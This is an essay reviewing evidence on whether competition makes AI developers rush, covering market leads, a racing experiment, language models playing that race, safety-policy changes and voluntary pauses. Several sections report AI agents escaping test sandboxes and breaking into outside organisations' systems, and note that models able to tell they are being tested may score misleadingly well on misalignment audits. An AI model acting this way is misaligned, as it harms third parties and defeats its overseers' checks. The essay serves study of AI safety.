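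Followers are months behind the leading AI developers. Edwards and Emberson (2026) found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026. That is slightly more than the three months Epoch AI found in October 2025. According to Epoch, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Chinese developers repeatedly matched earlier American models, but every model at the frontier in that period was American, so American developers as a group have held the lead much longer than any single model has.

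Developers face pressure to be fast even when leads are short. Goldstein and Salib point out that a developer can charge high prices only for tasks that free models cannot do, and the developers behind it keep shrinking that set of tasks. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) for o3 and $1.25 for its more capable successor, GPT-5. To keep charging a premium, a developer has to keep releasing better models. Anthropic told investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to remain competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

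Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter to 45 per cent over three months, which is still very fast. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi partly blames a period when its models compared poorly with OpenAI's. He expects a strong fourth quarter because Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5, which he considers the best model available. If he is right, a developer that falls behind loses sales within weeks but can win them back with its next good model.

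The racing argument's first premise, that arriving first is profitable, is therefore weaker than the comparison with a winner-take-all contest implies. Developers have a strong commercial reason not to release a model late, but the market gives them much less reason to think that one late release would ruin them.

### A race without a finish line

In *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) go further and reject the idea of a race altogether. They write about rivalry between the United States and China, but much of their case applies to companies too. The space race ended when astronauts planted a flag on the Moon, but AI has no such end point, because whoever is ahead today has to keep competing tomorrow. A state could win for good only by conquering its rival, wrecking its ability to do AI research or threatening it into permanent submission. Arbel and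 Tokson think politicians who want this should say so openly.

They also argue that racing ahead helps the followers. Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Meta released its Llama models openly, and DeepSeek built some versions of its R1 model on them. Meta's engineers then reportedly tried to reverse-engineer DeepSeek's methods.

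Followers can also learn from a company that tries to keep its methods secret. One way is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a rival's. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, did this by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges.

Sometimes followers only need to know that a method works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Researchers had long speculated that extra computation at this stage would bring new abilities. OpenAI said little about how it built o1, but the release showed that the approach was worth the money, and competitors shifted their efforts to it. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

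Some technologies spread more slowly. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, because they depend on factories, huge investments and skills that engineers learn only by practice. AI requires advanced chips, so part of the American lead could last for the same reason. Their examples also show followers catching up with leaders, not overtaking them. Still, the evidence of leakage weakens the case for hurrying. If a rival can copy an advance within months, a developer that took risks to be first gains only those months. And if followers rely on the leader's outputs and discoveries, they will probably slow down when the leader does.

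### Whether self-improving AI would make a lead last

The most serious reply is that past leads were short because people did the research. If AI systems take over that work, the developer with the best system also has the best researchers and can use them to build a still better system, a process called recursive self-improvement. A small lead could then grow until nobody could close it.

Suppose developer A is three months ahead of developer B on the same path. While capability doubles every six months, A's system is 1.4 times as capable as B's. If automated research then cuts the doubling time to one month, and A reaches that stage first, A's system will be eight times as capable as B's three months later. At that point B reaches the same stage and also begins doubling every month, so the ratio stays at eight and the lead stays at three months. The ratio would keep rising only if the doubling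 time kept getting shorter, and B would catch up if progress levelled off.

A's best chance of a lasting advantage would be to use those three months to do something B could not reverse, such as taking most of B's customers or buying up scarce chips. A might also keep its strongest system for its own research. Rivals then could not train on the system's answers or learn that its method worked, which are two of the ways followers have caught up.

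In June 2026 Anthropic said that AI could not yet build its own successors without human direction, but could do so sooner than most institutions are ready for, as Fortune (2026) reported. According to thezvi, Anthropic makes this the core of its business plan in its prospectus and claims that it will lose to its rivals without it. The company also tells investors, in a passage quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, that AI-driven research may advance its models' capabilities faster than its safety measures. Pursuing this advantage, which would outlast the others, therefore leaves the least time for caution.

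Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement would give anyone a lasting lead. Returns to research usually diminish, and language models have so far needed many times more computing power for each further step in performance. Chips, factories and electricity may ultimately limit progress. Software cannot produce these quickly, and Chinese companies may find them easier to obtain.

Progress so far does not settle whether automation makes leads grow. By OpenAI's own count, its agents already do more work than its researchers, so leads should have begun to grow if a little automation were enough. Open models did fall a month further behind between late 2025 and spring 2026, but a change that small could easily be noise. Frequent changes at the top of the index suggest that leads are not growing. They might still grow once automation passes a threshold that developers have not yet reached.

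The argument that competition makes AI developers rush may require only that they and their investors believe the reward for being first is large. Anthropic's market value after its first day of trading was $1.8 trillion, about 51 times its revenue over the twelve months to September. Investors are paying for profits they expect much later. They may be greatly overestimating those profits, since the research firm New Constructs valued the company at only $150 billion. But executives who expect an enormous and permanent reward have the same reason to hurry whether or not it exists.

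Governments can act on such a belief too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) criticizes policymakers who remove safety oversight in the hope of dominating AI, and argues that national security calls for stronger rules. Arbel and Tokson suspect that talk of an AI race also helps create one.

### Where customers reward safety

Competition may also push companies towards safer products. Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that pressure to release new models has given developers a strong incentive to build better alignment tools. His main example is Petri, an automated auditor that puts a model through realistic conversations to try to draw out deception, flattery, sabotage and help with misuse. A second AI model then scores the results. Developers can change their model and rerun the audit to see whether the score improves. Over 2025, scores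 for misaligned behaviour fell sharply at Anthropic and also improved at Google and OpenAI, even as their models became more capable.

Rinehart draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who held that a society finds out what is safe by trying things, making mistakes and correcting them. On this view, halting development would also halt the learning that safety depends on.

The improvement is evidence against the idea that competition always makes AI worse, but competition may not have caused it. Rinehart notes that xAI, which sells in the same market, did not share in the progress. The scores may also be too high for models that can tell when they are being tested, a problem Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus. The Hugging Face break-in came three months after Rinehart wrote. He allows for such setbacks, saying that nothing guarantees the trend will continue as models become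 much more capable.

Amodei has long argued that safety is good for business. In an interview cited in Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he said that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that the same qualities help to avert disaster. There is some support for this from the investment firm Menlo Ventures, whose survey produced the 2025 market shares. The firm credited Claude's success to accuracy in tasks such as coding and legal drafting, where customers care about precise and predictable behaviour.

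However, customers who pay for predictable code may not be paying to prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety spending are unclear, and that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled staff. In a sample week in July 2026, it gave safety 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research and development. If safety reliably brought in customers, a company would have a commercial reason to spend more on it and advertise the return.

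### Anthropic's race to the top

Anthropic's strategy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top," is to show that responsible practices are possible and then rely on recruits and the media, as well as customers, to press other companies into adopting them. He says it doesn't mean building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Anthropic also publishes its safety methods, which rivals can copy. Fast copying shortens a lead in capability, but it also helps safety methods spread.

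Amodei says the strategy works best for the company in the lead, because others feel more pressure to match it, but he admits that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic makes a poor trade-off by racing to build superintelligence so that it can lead on safety, because this draws others into both the race to build it and the race on safety. He thinks that might be worthwhile if the best current safety practice were good enough, but he considers it "woefully inadequate". He adds that a company can set an example from second place, and Amodei agrees that the strategy still works from there, though less powerfully. Applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may also name a safety practice as their reason for joining, which Mowshowitz worries could lead rivals to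 overestimate how much the practice matters.

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work within a company with access like an employee's. They are a recent example of how far a practice can spread. Anthropic committed to admitting them and OpenAI followed, as one would expect from the strategy. But according to Mowshowitz, neither company has given them the full access it promised, partly because both want to protect trade secrets.

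A practice that threatens a company's position is harder to spread. In 2023 Anthropic pledged to pause development if its models became too capable for it to keep safe, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, explained that such a promise by one company made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Anthropic's delay in November shows that it will still accept some losses alone. The race to the top seems able to spread practices that help companies recruit without losing much market share, but it has not yet made rivals match a long delay.

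### Who notices the harm and who pays for it

Whether the market rewards a precaution depends on whether the buyer can see the harm and would suffer from it.

| Harm | Who is likely to notice | Who bears most of the loss | What the buyer gains from prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers or broken code | The customer, often quickly | The customer | Most of the benefit |
| An agent breaks into another company's network | The other company | The other company | Protection from blame and lawsuits |
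| A user gets help with a biological weapon | Perhaps nobody until an attack | Strangers | Almost nothing |
| People lose control of an advanced system | Perhaps nobody until it is too late | Everyone | A tiny share of a benefit that everyone gets |

Suppose that a filter against weapons research reduces the expected harm to the public by $1 billion a year. It also blocks some harmless requests, which costs each of 10 million customers $10 a year, or $100 million in all. The filter is well worth having. But if the benefit is spread evenly over eight billion people, each customer's share is only about 12 cents a year. Customers who consider only their own costs and benefits will all prefer a rival without the filter.

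A large customer can punish a developer for keeping a safeguard. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* reports that the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a national security risk and barred it as a supplier after the company refused to lift its limits on how the Pentagon could use its technology. Anthropic's sales still grew rapidly, so a developer can sometimes lose a large customer over a safeguard and keep growing.

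If victims of an attack or a break-in can sue, liability could give AI companies a financial reason to take precautions that customers won't pay for. Amodei wants AI companies to be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, but thinks liability must be combined with regulation. Mowshowitz agrees that liability "cannot do the job on its own".

Companies may spend too little on safety partly because they cannot lose more than they have. Suppose an accident that would cause $10 trillion of damage has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but a company worth $1.8 trillion can lose at most its full value, so its own expected loss is $1.8 billion a year. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Many victims of a catastrophe might also be unable to sue or to prove which system had harmed them.

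Liability based on fault is also weak in a race because courts often judge reasonable care by an industry's usual practice. If every developer moves at the same dangerous speed, a court may find that none of them was careless. Such a rule can encourage better testing but do little to slow development. In Choi and colleagues' model, even a well-chosen level of liability leaves firms a reason to rush for market share.

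Insurance could reward care before anything goes wrong. If insurers charged less to developers with stronger security and better tests, developers would pay each year for the risks they take, and insurers would have their own reason to check developers' claims. A legal duty to carry insurance would extend this to companies that would otherwise go without. But insurers have to be willing to sell the cover. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may not be able to insure itself adequately against claims over harm from its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Insurers are good at spreading frequent losses that affect their clients separately. They would have no past record from which to price an AI catastrophe, and it could affect many clients at once.

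## What people and companies do when a rival is close

The economic models assume the racing argument's second premise, that moving faster leaves less time and fewer resources for safety. To test it, researchers have to watch people choose between speed and safety while a rival does the same. In an experiment, they can set the rules and record every choice, but the stakes are small. Companies make these choices with real stakes, but outsiders see only some of them, and a company usually has several reasons for what it does.

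### An AI race played for money

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, the two players chose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in that round. The table shows a player's earnings for one round, in units worth 2 pence.

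| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so players didn't know which round would be the last. The expected length was nine rounds. The player who had taken more steps by the end won 100 units, or £2, and players who tied split the prize.

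Choosing Unsafe created a risk that the winner, or either player in a tie, would suffer a setback at the end of the race and lose everything they had earned in it. The loser faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, which was fixed for each pair. Under the 90 per cent maximum, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 45 per cent chance of losing everything.

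In a nine-round race, these rules give a player the following expected earnings. The last column shows how often participants chose Unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe once, against a rival who is always Safe | Participants' Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.2 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 103.0 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 99.4 | 56% |

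Under the two higher maximums, players do far better if both always choose Safe than if both always choose Unsafe. But a player can beat a rival who always chooses Safe by choosing Unsafe just once, winning the whole prize at little risk. According to the racing argument, companies face this temptation. Under the 10 per cent maximum there is no real dilemma, because two players who always choose Unsafe earn slightly more than two who always choose Safe.

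Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose Safe more often under the 90 per cent maximum than under the 60 per cent one. They also expected a person's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often that person chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held in the main analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. People chose Unsafe equally often under both maximums, and those who picked the cautious gambles were no more careful in the race than those who picked the bold ones.

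The researchers added the 10 per cent group later. Its members chose Unsafe somewhat more often, but more than two thirds of them were South African, compared with under a quarter of the 60 per cent group. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk. A large change in the danger to participants themselves therefore made little difference to their choices.

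Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for what did predict Unsafe choices, and found that the clearest predictor was the rival's last move. For a player who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. If the chance would otherwise have been 50 per cent, this raises it to about 65 per cent. They attribute this to staying Safe being a bigger disadvantage when the rival is gaining speed. They found this pattern only after their predictions had failed, so a new experiment would have to confirm it. They also warn that it doesn't prove that one move caused the next, because each choice depends on everything that has happened in the race so far.

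The evidence on falling behind, which the paper is named after, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the pattern reversed, and those who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often.

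The game's rules may explain part of the effect of falling behind. Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could choose Unsafe without expecting a setback and earn 1.4 more units a round, whatever the rival did. An AI company that is behind can still suffer a setback, because its systems can cause accidents even if it never takes the lead.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people choose Unsafe more often when they have one. Testing that would require a group who played alone for the same rewards. Earlier experiments on contests come closer to answering the question. According to Fernández Domingos and Han's review of them, people often take greater risks when their chance of winning is low or when the winner takes most of the reward, although this depends on the rules and the players.

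A participant who chose Unsafe in the game also risked only their own earnings, whereas a serious AI accident would hurt people who had no part in the decision. If a setback hurt the rival too, players might be more careful, since most people dislike harming others. They might also be more reckless, since choosing Safe would not protect them from the other player's setback. A version in which one player's setback wiped out both players' earnings would be closer to the shared risk in the debate about AI.

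### The same race between language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe least often (17 per cent of the time), followed by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 (22 per cent) and Claude Opus 5 (33 per cent). GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54 per cent of the time, close to the 56 per cent for humans. Google's three Gemini models chose it between 73 and 83 per cent of the time.

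People also differed from one another much more than the runs of a single model did. Pham and colleagues sorted all the games into eleven groups by the similarity of their sequences of moves. Every group included games played by people, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into just three groups. A model can therefore match people's average and play very differently from them.

Some AI models responded to risk far more than people did. Gemini 3 Flash chose Unsafe every time under the 10 per cent maximum, but only 54 per cent of the time under the 90 per cent maximum. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe at low risk and almost never at high risk. This sharp switch is closer to the predictions of a model by Fernández Domingos and Han, in which players copy whichever strategy earns more. Pham and colleagues calculate that, with strong copying, its players would choose Unsafe 99 per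 cent of the time under the 10 per cent maximum, 98 per cent under the 60 per cent and 2 per cent under the 90 per cent. People's rate of Unsafe choices moved by only eight percentage points. The version of the model that best fits people assumes weak copying and a good deal of randomness. This is also a reason for caution about the economic models of the AI race, which assume that developers always choose the option with the highest payoff.

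Instructions had the largest effect on the language models. Pham and colleagues told some of them how willing their company's executive was to take risks. The share of Unsafe choices was about 50 to 98 percentage points higher with the boldest description than with the most cautious one, depending on the model. If a company let AI agents decide how much testing to do, the amount of testing might depend more on which model it chose and how it worded its instructions than on anything a rival did.

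The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither result supports a simple rule that more competitors mean more risk, but the payoffs also changed with the number of players, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding competitors.

How well the models understood the game is also uncertain. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model than the seven they compared. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time. So a language model can give a sensible-looking answer in every round without following the race.

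### Rushed launches and shorter tests

Two chatbot launches in February 2023 are clear examples of companies hurrying because of each other. OpenAI's ChatGPT had gained millions of users over the winter. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, and the next day Microsoft presented a version of its search engine Bing built on OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know "that we made them dance", meaning Google.

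Both products had problems within days. Bard got a fact about a space telescope wrong in Google's promotional material, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value. Microsoft limited the length of conversations with Bing's chatbot after it told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reported that an employee who had tested Bard had asked Google not to launch it.

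Customers could see these faults, and the companies could correct them easily. Later complaints were about tests for much more serious dangers. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. According to the Washington Post's *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* (2024), OpenAI's staff had to fit their tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date. OpenAI denied that it had cut corners. A member of the team responsible said that a week had been enough to finish the tests, but admitted that the schedule had been squeezed.

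In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that some testers now had only days to examine a new model, whereas one person who had tested GPT-4 had six months. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI attributed the shorter testing time to more efficient methods, including automated tests.

The timing fits the racing argument. GPT-4 had no close rival when OpenAI tested it, and by 2025 OpenAI had several. But the number of days of testing is a rough measure of care, because automated tests can do in hours what took people weeks. GPT-4 was also the first system of its strength, and OpenAI may have tested it longer because nobody knew what to expect.

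### What the companies' own rules allow

Written safety policies can be better evidence of motive than launch dates, because companies sometimes state in them how a rival's conduct would affect their own. When OpenAI announced the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first have to confirm that the situation had changed and judge that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

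The clause resembles what participants did in the experiment, where a rival's Unsafe move made an Unsafe reply more likely. It differs in its last condition, in which OpenAI promises not to lower its safeguards as far as a careless rival has. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether OpenAI had kept that promise, because they would have to compare safeguards inside two companies.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy assigns models to AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and requires stronger safeguards at each level. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so that the next requirements would be ready before it needed them. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had not kept the promise in its original form. Anthropic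 replied that in October 2024 it had changed how the levels worked, and that its policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the policy lacked the detailed tests for warning signs that Anthropic had promised in 2023.

This change may have had nothing to do with rivals. It is hard to specify safeguards for systems that don't exist yet, and a company with no competitors might have missed the same deadline. Competition played a part, however, when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that month that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

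A company that follows this rule can be more cautious when it has a bigger lead, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. With its American rivals so close, Anthropic could seldom be sure it had a significant lead. Both companies' policies show that they expect a rival's behaviour to affect their own. But such a clause only gives permission, so a company may still decide to hold a system back.

### Delays that a company chose alone

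OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in two months. The first pause came in August 2026, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed test environment, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to deploy, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. It also shifted resources to safety.

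In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. The news site TechCrunch links the pause to a series of security incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). In one, an agent reached a public chatbot service during a training task. OpenAI says it used the time for safety and security work. It did not give the length of the pause in its November statement, but GPT-6.2 Astra was on the market by early December, about ten weeks after the pause began.

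On 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behaviour. Meta said it also delayed its Muse model that autumn over safety and security concerns.

OpenAI has not quantified the "competitive cost" of its September pause, and it had a reason to emphasize that cost because it was arguing for shared standards. In the same statement, OpenAI complained that it makes safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", whereas participants in the experiment saw each other's every move. A company that cannot see how careful its rivals are may underestimate them and relax precautions that they are still taking.

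In November 2026, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model until January. The National reports that, according to Amodei, no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. The delay was voluntary, but it may still have been a response to critics. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 protesters had gathered outside the company's headquarters on the day of its market debut to demand a ban on AI that builds its own successors. Days before that, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

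Anthropic used the time mainly to move staff to safety work and improve its security. Nolan reports that the staff came mostly from the pretraining and reinforcement learning teams, which train models, and from the team that runs the finished models. Their new assignments have no end date. The company is also setting up computing systems that better protect its models' weights from theft, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

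In an essay covered in Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, Amodei says the delay helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. If he is right, this is unusually direct support for the premise that speed takes resources from safety, because Anthropic found the issues once it slowed down and moved people from building models to checking systems. The total doesn't show how many were serious, though, and Anthropic might have found many of them later anyway.

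Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models because they had not met its standards for more capable systems. It limited the internal use of one model while tests continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Amodei called these delays "costly". The company kept competing, however. It continued smaller research projects and, on 9 November, announced new versions of two of its strongest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

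Investors did not appear to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced it, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The shares had fallen below their initial price the week before, and share prices move for many reasons, so the rise doesn't show that investors reward caution. But it is evidence against the idea that investors are sure to punish a listed company for a six-week delay.

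The six-week delay is nearly as long as a model typically stays at the top of Epoch AI's index. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, stopping all work for six weeks would lose as much progress as stopping for twelve weeks would have a year before. Anthropic lost less than that because it delayed only one stage of the work.

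In a trial, Anthropic keeps each newly trained model out of research on its successors for 14 days. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends that all developers wait 60 to 90 days. The difference gives a rough idea of how much longer a company would accept waiting under a common rule than it waits alone. Reuters attributes the gap to investors' demand for new models and the need to keep pace with rivals.

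The racing argument predicts this gap, but competitive pressure may not be its only cause. Anthropic calls its rule a trial and may lengthen it, and a company trying something for the first time might start small even without rivals. Amodei may also have asked lawmakers for more than he expects to get.

Each delay of known length lasted only weeks, and none began in a calm period. OpenAI paused after incidents, and Anthropic acted amid criticism from people it had long regarded as allies.

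### What the companies blamed for the break-ins

Other developers had incidents like those behind OpenAI's first pause. Within about two months, four developers disclosed that their agents had broken into outside systems during tests. The table is based on KTVU, except for Anthropic's explanation, which comes from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

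| Developer | Disclosed in 2026 | Victims | Published explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July | Hugging Face, among others | Stolen login details and a previously unknown software flaw |
| Anthropic | 30 July | Three organizations | Wrongly configured tests |
| Meta | 5 August | One company | A wrongly configured test that left the model connected to the internet |
| Google | 18 September | Three companies, in May | Guessed passwords, and login details that were publicly available |

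None of these explanations includes haste as a cause. That isn't strong evidence that haste played no part, because the explanations are mostly about how the agents got out of the test or into the other company's systems. A wrong setting explains why a test was connected to the internet, but not why nobody checked the setting first. The staff may have lacked time or experience, or assumed that an outside contractor had checked. Irregular, an AI security startup, was running the test in which Meta's model broke out.

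It also took some of the companies a long time to learn what their agents had done, or at least to say so. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion a week before OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs. Google disclosed its break-ins four months after they happened, and only when the Wall Street Journal asked. More people assigned to monitoring might have caught some of these cases sooner, and both OpenAI and Anthropic later moved staff or resources toward it. This suggests that they came to think they had put too little into it, but it doesn't show whether competition was the reason.

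Four rivals could have failed in similar ways because they were all under pressure to hurry, or equally because their technology was at a similar level. The developers are only months apart, so their models probably became skilled enough to break out of a test at about the same time. All of them may have relied on test environments that had been good enough for weaker models. In that case, even a company without rivals would have had the same failure, unless it had moved slowly enough to notice what its models could now do.

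### Telling competition from other causes

Causes other than competition could explain much of this record. People make mistakes in any new field. Executives may hurry even without a rival because they want to cure diseases or become famous. A company may also have weak security because it grew fast and never learned to do better. A shared limit on the speed of development would relieve competitive pressure, but a company whose staff set up tests wrongly needs better procedures, and one with impatient founders may resist any limit.

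These causes should produce different patterns of behavior. If competition is the cause, a developer should test less when a rival has just overtaken it or is about to release a model, and more when its lead is long. Ambition would make it hurry whether or not a rival is close. Errors and weak security should have little to do with rivals' release dates, except that people tired from rushing to compete make more mistakes.

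Researchers could check whether companies shorten testing when a rival is close if companies published when they finished training each model, how long they tested it, how many people worked on the tests and when they set the release date. The lead on Epoch AI's index changes often enough to give researchers a fair number of cases to compare. They would have to account for the growth of automated testing and for stronger models needing more testing. Companies currently publish too little for such a study, and the reports of shortened tests come mostly from unnamed employees.

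Internal records would be more revealing than release dates. An investigator would want to know whether staff asked for more time before a test or a launch, who refused it, and whether that person mentioned a competitor. Incident reports could routinely include this information alongside the technical explanation. In most of the cases above, the public has only the company's own account of what went wrong. The reports on GPT-4o and on shorter testing times come closer to providing this information, since people involved described pressure to meet a date or keep up with rivals, but OpenAI disputes what the reports imply.

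Experiments could fill another part of the gap. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding a group that plays alone and a version with shared risk. They also suggest testing whether monitoring, commitments or a coordinated slowdown would stop players from trading Unsafe moves. This would show whether players become careful again once they no longer fear that their rival will speed up.

Anthropic's delay is a small natural experiment, because its rivals know that it will not begin pretraining its next model before January. If they hurry mainly because they fear falling behind, they now have a little room to test for longer. If they keep to their schedules or try to use the six weeks to pull ahead, the delay will not have made them more careful. The result would not be conclusive, since a rival's schedule depends on much else, such as when its new data centres are ready.

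## Do the fastest companies survive?

The survival claim is that fast developers displace careful ones even if nobody decides to cut corners. Rushed launches and weakened policies are a poor test of this claim because they show what companies decide, not which companies grow. The claim could also apply to AI systems themselves, since a system that people use and copy more becomes more common whatever its makers intended.

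### Three conditions for selection

In 1970, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ (variation), later generations resemble earlier ones (inheritance), and some variants spread faster than others. None of these conditions requires genes, so they can hold outside biology. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) uses web browsers as an example. Chrome added features and gained users, while Internet Explorer became slow and insecure and lost users. Microsoft retired Internet Explorer in 2022, after it had moved to a new browser built on the same technology as Chrome.

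AI companies meet the conditions for selection only loosely. They differ in how cautious they are, but only a handful are at the frontier. Staff keep up a company's habits and take some with them when they leave to found another. Inheritance is still weak, because managers can rewrite a policy in a day, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pause pledge. Companies also grow at different rates, but selection favours speed only if being less careful causes the faster growth. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in sales in 2026, and nobody has shown that either company's level of caution affected this.

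AI systems fit Lewontin's conditions better than companies do. Many different models are on the market, and customers adapt them further. Developers reuse designs, data and training environments, so a new model resembles earlier ones even if engineers train it from scratch. Some models attract many users and imitators, and developers retire others. But wolves and lapdogs also meet these conditions, so we can't tell from the conditions alone which traits will spread.

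### Markets as a form of selection

The economist Armen Alchian applied the idea to companies in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He argued that markets select companies by their profits, whatever their owners were trying to do, because companies that keep losing money go out of business. He imagined travellers who each pick a road out of Chicago at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Before long, only the travellers on that road are still driving, and an observer might think they had planned well. In Alchian's version, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and profit to natural selection.

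Alchian added that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to bold and lucky people rather than careful ones. In AI, this would make commercial success a bad guide to safety. If a hundred companies skip a precaution and thirty of them have a ruinous accident, the other seventy will look efficient and attract imitators.

Edith Penrose, also an economist, objected in *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm* (1952) that companies have no genes. Unlike animals, managers can see a danger coming and change what their company does, or try to change the market around it. She also doubted that Alchian could leave motives out of his argument. Animals compete because they have more young than their surroundings can feed, whereas companies compete because people want profits.

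Managers who expect to lose customers to a faster rival can speed up before they lose any, so careful companies can stop being careful even if none goes bankrupt. Managers can also ask the government for a rule that binds the rival too, as the heads of several AI companies have done.

Outside economics, the survival claim is best known from *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Moloch is an ancient god to whom people were said to sacrifice their children, and Alexander uses the name for competition that leaves everyone worse off. In his account, when people compete for one thing, someone gains an advantage by giving up something else of value. Those who give it up prosper and the rest die out, until everyone has given it up and nobody is ahead any more. One of his examples is a factory owner who would like to pay his workers better but would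 lose his business to cheaper rivals if he did.

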